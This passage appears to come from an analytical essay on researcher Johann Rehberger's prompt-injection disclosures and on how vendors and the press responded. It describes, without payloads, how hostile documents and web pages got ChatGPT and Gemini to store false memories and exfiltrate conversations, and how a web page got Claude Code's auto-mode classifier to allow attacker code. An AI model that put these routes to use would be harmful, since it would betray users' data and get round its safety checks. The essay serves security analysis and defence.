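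This matters most for Excessive Agency, which rose from sixth place to third in 2026. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said this was the risk where expert judgment and the incident record match most clearly. But OWASP's 2023 definition listed prompt injection as a possible cause of Excessive Agency, so some incidents in that category may have started with an injection.

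Even specialists can disagree about what counts as prompt injection. On 27 August 2026 Willison wrote about Rehberger's attack on auto mode in Claude Code, where a classifier decides which of the agent's commands to allow. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time. It got the agent to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup. Willison tagged the post as prompt injection, but three days later he accepted a reader's objection that Claude had never followed any malicious instructions from the website, and called the technique a "confused environment attack".

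Expert votes can also be biased. Many of OWASP's contributors and sponsors come from security companies, which benefit when customers worry about these attacks. A vivid demonstration may also influence a voter more than thousands of database entries. If experts have overrated prompt injection, Rehberger may have contributed to the mistake, and his influence would be less useful but still as large.

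### *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*

Eight months before OWASP published its figures, Rehberger had given his own view of what a lack of attacks means. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison quoted in December 2025, borrows a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in which an organization ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the violation gradually becomes normal practice. People have used the concept to help explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

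Rehberger argues that AI vendors are wrong to let LLM output trigger actions with serious consequences, because that output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so vendors relax their precautions or stop asking a human to check. In his words, organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

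Willison wrote that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and wondered whether anybody would care about the problem without one.

OWASP and Rehberger agree that a shortage of incidents shouldn't reassure anyone. OWASP thinks incidents are rare because defenders are working hard, while Rehberger thinks their rarity encourages defenders to stop. Each could be right about different organizations, since OWASP refers to "mature teams" that already spend money on defense, while Rehberger is criticizing companies that give unreliable models more and more freedom. Claude Code's auto mode fits his description fairly well, because Anthropic had recently made it the default, leaving a classifier to make decisions that a user might otherwise have made. But Anthropic also claimed that auto mode was effective against prompt injection, so the company wasn't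 relying only on the absence of attacks.

Rehberger's argument fails to distinguish a company that has been lucky from one that has judged the risk correctly. Some precautions are unnecessary, and a company that drops one without harm may have learned something. The shuttle's engineers had physical evidence of the danger because they had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights. The nearest equivalent for AI is the kind of demonstration that Rehberger publishes. These demonstrations prove that the attacks can work on real products, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

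OWASP and Rehberger give similar practical advice, which developers can follow without knowing why the incident count is low. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP tells developers to assume an injection will eventually succeed, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. After the auto mode attack, Rehberger recommended running unattended coding agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping credentials out of their reach.

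## Press coverage and the vendors' replies

Vendors have often disagreed with Rehberger about how serious his findings are. The technology press covered three of these disagreements, over ChatGPT's memory in 2024, Gemini's memory in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026.

### False memories in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a long-term memory that carried facts about a user from one conversation to the next. Rehberger found that outside content could write to it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes: a document in a connected Google or Microsoft account, an uploaded image, and a web page. Instructions from a web page didn't work at first. Rehberger suspected that OpenAI had quietly added some protection, but he still sometimes got past it.

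Rehberger reported the ChatGPT memory flaw in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it didn't consider the flaw a security vulnerability. Rehberger objected that an outsider could add to a user's stored memories or delete them all, and so influence every later conversation. He kept arguing the point in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, where he used a planted memory to stop ChatGPT from working at all.

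In June he sent OpenAI a second report with a video of a complete attack, which he called SpAIware. The planted memory made ChatGPT send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an attacker's server. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the data left through the Markdown image leak. OpenAI had partly closed that leak in ChatGPT's web app in December 2023, but then released macOS and Android apps that still had it.

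In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS app so that attackers could no longer use images to send the data out. A website or document could still plant memories, which was the problem Rehberger had reported in May. He presented the attack at a conference on September 20.

The working demonstration therefore only partly changed OpenAI's mind. OpenAI made no fix after Rehberger's first report, but made one within about three months of the second. That fix blocked a kind of leak that OpenAI had already decided to block on the web, and nothing in Rehberger's account suggests that the company ever accepted the planting of memories as a security flaw.

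The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story that month, and some retellings did not distinguish the false memories from the leak. PC Perspective's *OpenAI’s Long Term Memory Can Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2024) reported that OpenAI changed its mind after a demonstration that convinced ChatGPT the user was a 102-year-old flat-earther. But false memories of that kind were the subject of the first report, which OpenAI had closed. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) called the flaw "now-patched", which was true of the leak. TechSpot correctly called the fix partial.

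Bruce Schneier (2024) relayed the story on his well-known security blog on 1 October, in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*. He referred to Rehberger only as "a researcher", though the name appears in an article quoted by a commenter. Two other comments misunderstood the attack, suggesting that it might corrupt a memory shared by all ChatGPT users, when it affected only the person who had opened the hostile content. The post is good evidence that the finding reached people, but they could easily have missed who made it.

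OpenAI's fix is much better evidence that the leak was real than this press coverage, which doesn't independently confirm it. Al-Sibai, in *You Can Insert False Memories Into ChatGPT, Researcher Finds*, credited Ars Technica, and SC Media credited The Hacker News, which had quoted Rehberger's post word for word.

The news reports also can't have pushed OpenAI to fix the app, because they describe a fix it had already released. The prospect of publication may have helped. Responsible disclosure relies on that prospect, and it means the press often covers a flaw after the vendor has acted.

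### Gemini's memory

In February 2025 Ars Technica covered a similar attack on Google's Gemini. Google had tried to prevent such attacks by generally keeping Gemini from using its memory tool while it processed untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains how Rehberger got around this safeguard. A hostile document set up a request that took effect only after the user's next ordinary reply, and Gemini then saved false information as if the user had asked it to. Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he had told Google about the delaying technique.

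Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger's post gives the rating without much explanation, but Google gave Ars Technica further reasons in a statement that Fudzilla reproduced. Google said an attacker would have to trick the user into summarizing a malicious document and then into triggering the planted text. It also said that Gemini's memory had little effect on a user's session and that the attack wouldn't scale.

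Rehberger replied that the effect on one person could still be significant, since false information might influence later conversations and decisions. He thought getting a user to continue the conversation was "probably not that difficult". He expected hidden instructions to become harder to notice as models accepted longer documents. But he acknowledged that Gemini clearly notifies users when it saves a memory and gives them a link to review it.

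Google's argument about scale is its best, because the attacker has to get a document to each victim and only paying subscribers had the memory feature at the time. The argument about trickery is weaker, because people routinely ask chatbots to summarize documents that others wrote. Judging the feature by its effect on a single session is also odd, since its purpose is to carry information between sessions.

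Rehberger and the vendors disagree partly over whether to rate a flaw alone or together with whatever an attacker might combine it with. A false memory about someone's age does little harm by itself, but in ChatGPT, a planted memory became a serious privacy problem once Rehberger combined it with the image leak. Google rated the memory flaw alone, as OpenAI had in May 2024, while Rehberger pointed to the ChatGPT attack as a sign of what could follow.

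Some coverage made the Gemini attack sound worse than it was. Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, which credits Ars Technica, called the result a "permanent addition", and the OECD monitor's AI-written summary used "permanently corrupts". The false memories persisted across sessions, but users could find and delete them.

### xAI's "Informational" label

In December 2024 Rehberger published details of several security problems in Grok, xAI's chatbot. Attackers could use prompt injection to manipulate its answers and leak users' information. They could also target particular people, because Grok's built-in instructions included the user's name, account handle and location. Rehberger had spent weeks answering xAI's questions about severity and impact before the company closed every report as "Informational". Willison commented that xAI didn't "seem to be taking the problem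 seriously".

The next day, Willison quoted Rehberger's announcement that Anthropic had fixed an image leak in its Claude iPhone app. GitHub had fixed a similar leak in Copilot Chat that June. One company might fix a data leak while another closed a report of one as "informational" rather than treating it as a vulnerability, so that label is weak evidence that a flaw is harmless.

A company that can't stop outside content from influencing its model also has a reason not to classify the problem as a security flaw. Rehberger has the opposite incentive, since his reputation depends partly on finding important flaws.

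### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic had made strong claims for auto mode before Rehberger attacked it. In August 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* lists several kinds of testing and concludes that "[o]n every measure we tested, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review."

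In one test, 1,053 paid developers were each asked, partway through a session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. Willison wrote on 8 August that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

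Rehberger's test came less than three weeks later. On 26 August, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that a request to summarize a web page had led to code execution in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials. According to the developer Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are far too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. But ten successes in 15 runs show that the result wasn't a fluke.

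Rehberger's result and Anthropic's zero can both be correct, because Trajectory Labs hadn't tested his attack. The evaluation's 720 runs covered only 72 different attacks, each run ten times. The repeats show how reliably Claude resists those attacks, but they don't test new ones. Even if the 72 were a random sample of everything attackers might try, about 4% of all attacks could still work and the sample could plausibly have missed them all. Real attackers also keep looking until they find something that works, as Rehberger did, rather than choosing at random.

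Willison (2026) wrote about the attack on 27 August, and Jessica Lyons reported it in The Register the next day. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) appeared in The Next Web on 1 September, crediting Lyons and linking to Rehberger's post. Although Willison wrote first, Lyons may have learned of the attack directly from Rehberger's blog.

Willison and Constantin reported the attack's success rate less precisely than Rehberger had. Rehberger gave a range and warned that the sample was small. Willison wrote that Rehberger "claims" the attack "works 80% of the time", which is the top of the range and comes from a single set of five runs. Constantin wrote "up to 80%" of attempts. Both were repeating Rehberger's results, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figure.

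Rehberger had presented the attack as indirect prompt injection, although he also wrote that such an attack "does not tell the model what to do". On 30 August, Willison accepted the objection that this wasn't classic prompt injection. That helps Anthropic on one point, because its zero was for prompt injection and an attack of another kind doesn't contradict it. The distinction matters little to a user whose computer has just run an attacker's code, but it matters more to people building defenses because, as Crosley points out, a filter that looks for planted instructions would have found nothing.

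Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed, according to Constantin. Crosley, drawing on Rehberger's post, writes that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier that can't guarantee security. On this view, users should rely on the same isolation and network limits that Rehberger recommends. Both accounts of Anthropic's position come from Rehberger, who disputed it.

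Crosley considered the reply honest but thought Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Rehberger thought the two messages were inconsistent. The reply is consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode does at least as well as manual review, because a person clicking through approvals might have accepted the same harmless-looking steps. It is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic's Cat Wu told Willison at a public event in July, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". People who heard that could reasonably have expected more than a convenience feature.

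Anthropic tightened auto mode on 1 September, six days after Rehberger's post. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates* (2026) describes a new rule that stopped auto mode from automatically approving several risky kinds of action, such as fetching cloud credentials or evading network restrictions, unless the user's setup marked them as expected. The same day, Claude Code also began asking before it first read a file outside the project's folder. On 2 September, Anthropic added an option for unattended machines to automatically deny any action that would otherwise need a person's approval.

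Despite the timing, Anthropic may not have added the new rule and the file prompt because of Rehberger or the press. Crosley notes that Anthropic didn't claim either one would have stopped this attack. Anthropic's release notes (2026) also list new auto mode restrictions in June, July and August, so more in September would have been likely anyway.

Anthropic made Claude Code more cautious in some ways and less cautious in others. On the day Rehberger published, it let users switch to auto mode with one keystroke from an approval request. On 6 November it made auto mode stricter in some setups, so that Claude Code would ask the user or refuse when Anthropic's server couldn't check an action. Three days later, it let Claude turn on add-ons that Claude had written, without asking the user.

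### The lethal trifecta in *The Economist*

In September 2025 *The Economist* used the term "lethal trifecta" in two articles, about three months after Willison coined it. The articles took his explanation of the problem well beyond the technology press, but they are little evidence of how widely Rehberger's own work was known. Willison's post hadn't named the people who found the flaws, so a journalist could explain the term accurately without knowing of Rehberger's part in it.

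News about a particular flaw is more likely to name the person who found it, because the report is about the discovery. The Hacker News, Techzine and The Next Web all named Rehberger. Such reports go out of date quickly as vendors change their products, but a general term remains useful. When Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic employee, wrote on Twitter that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta".
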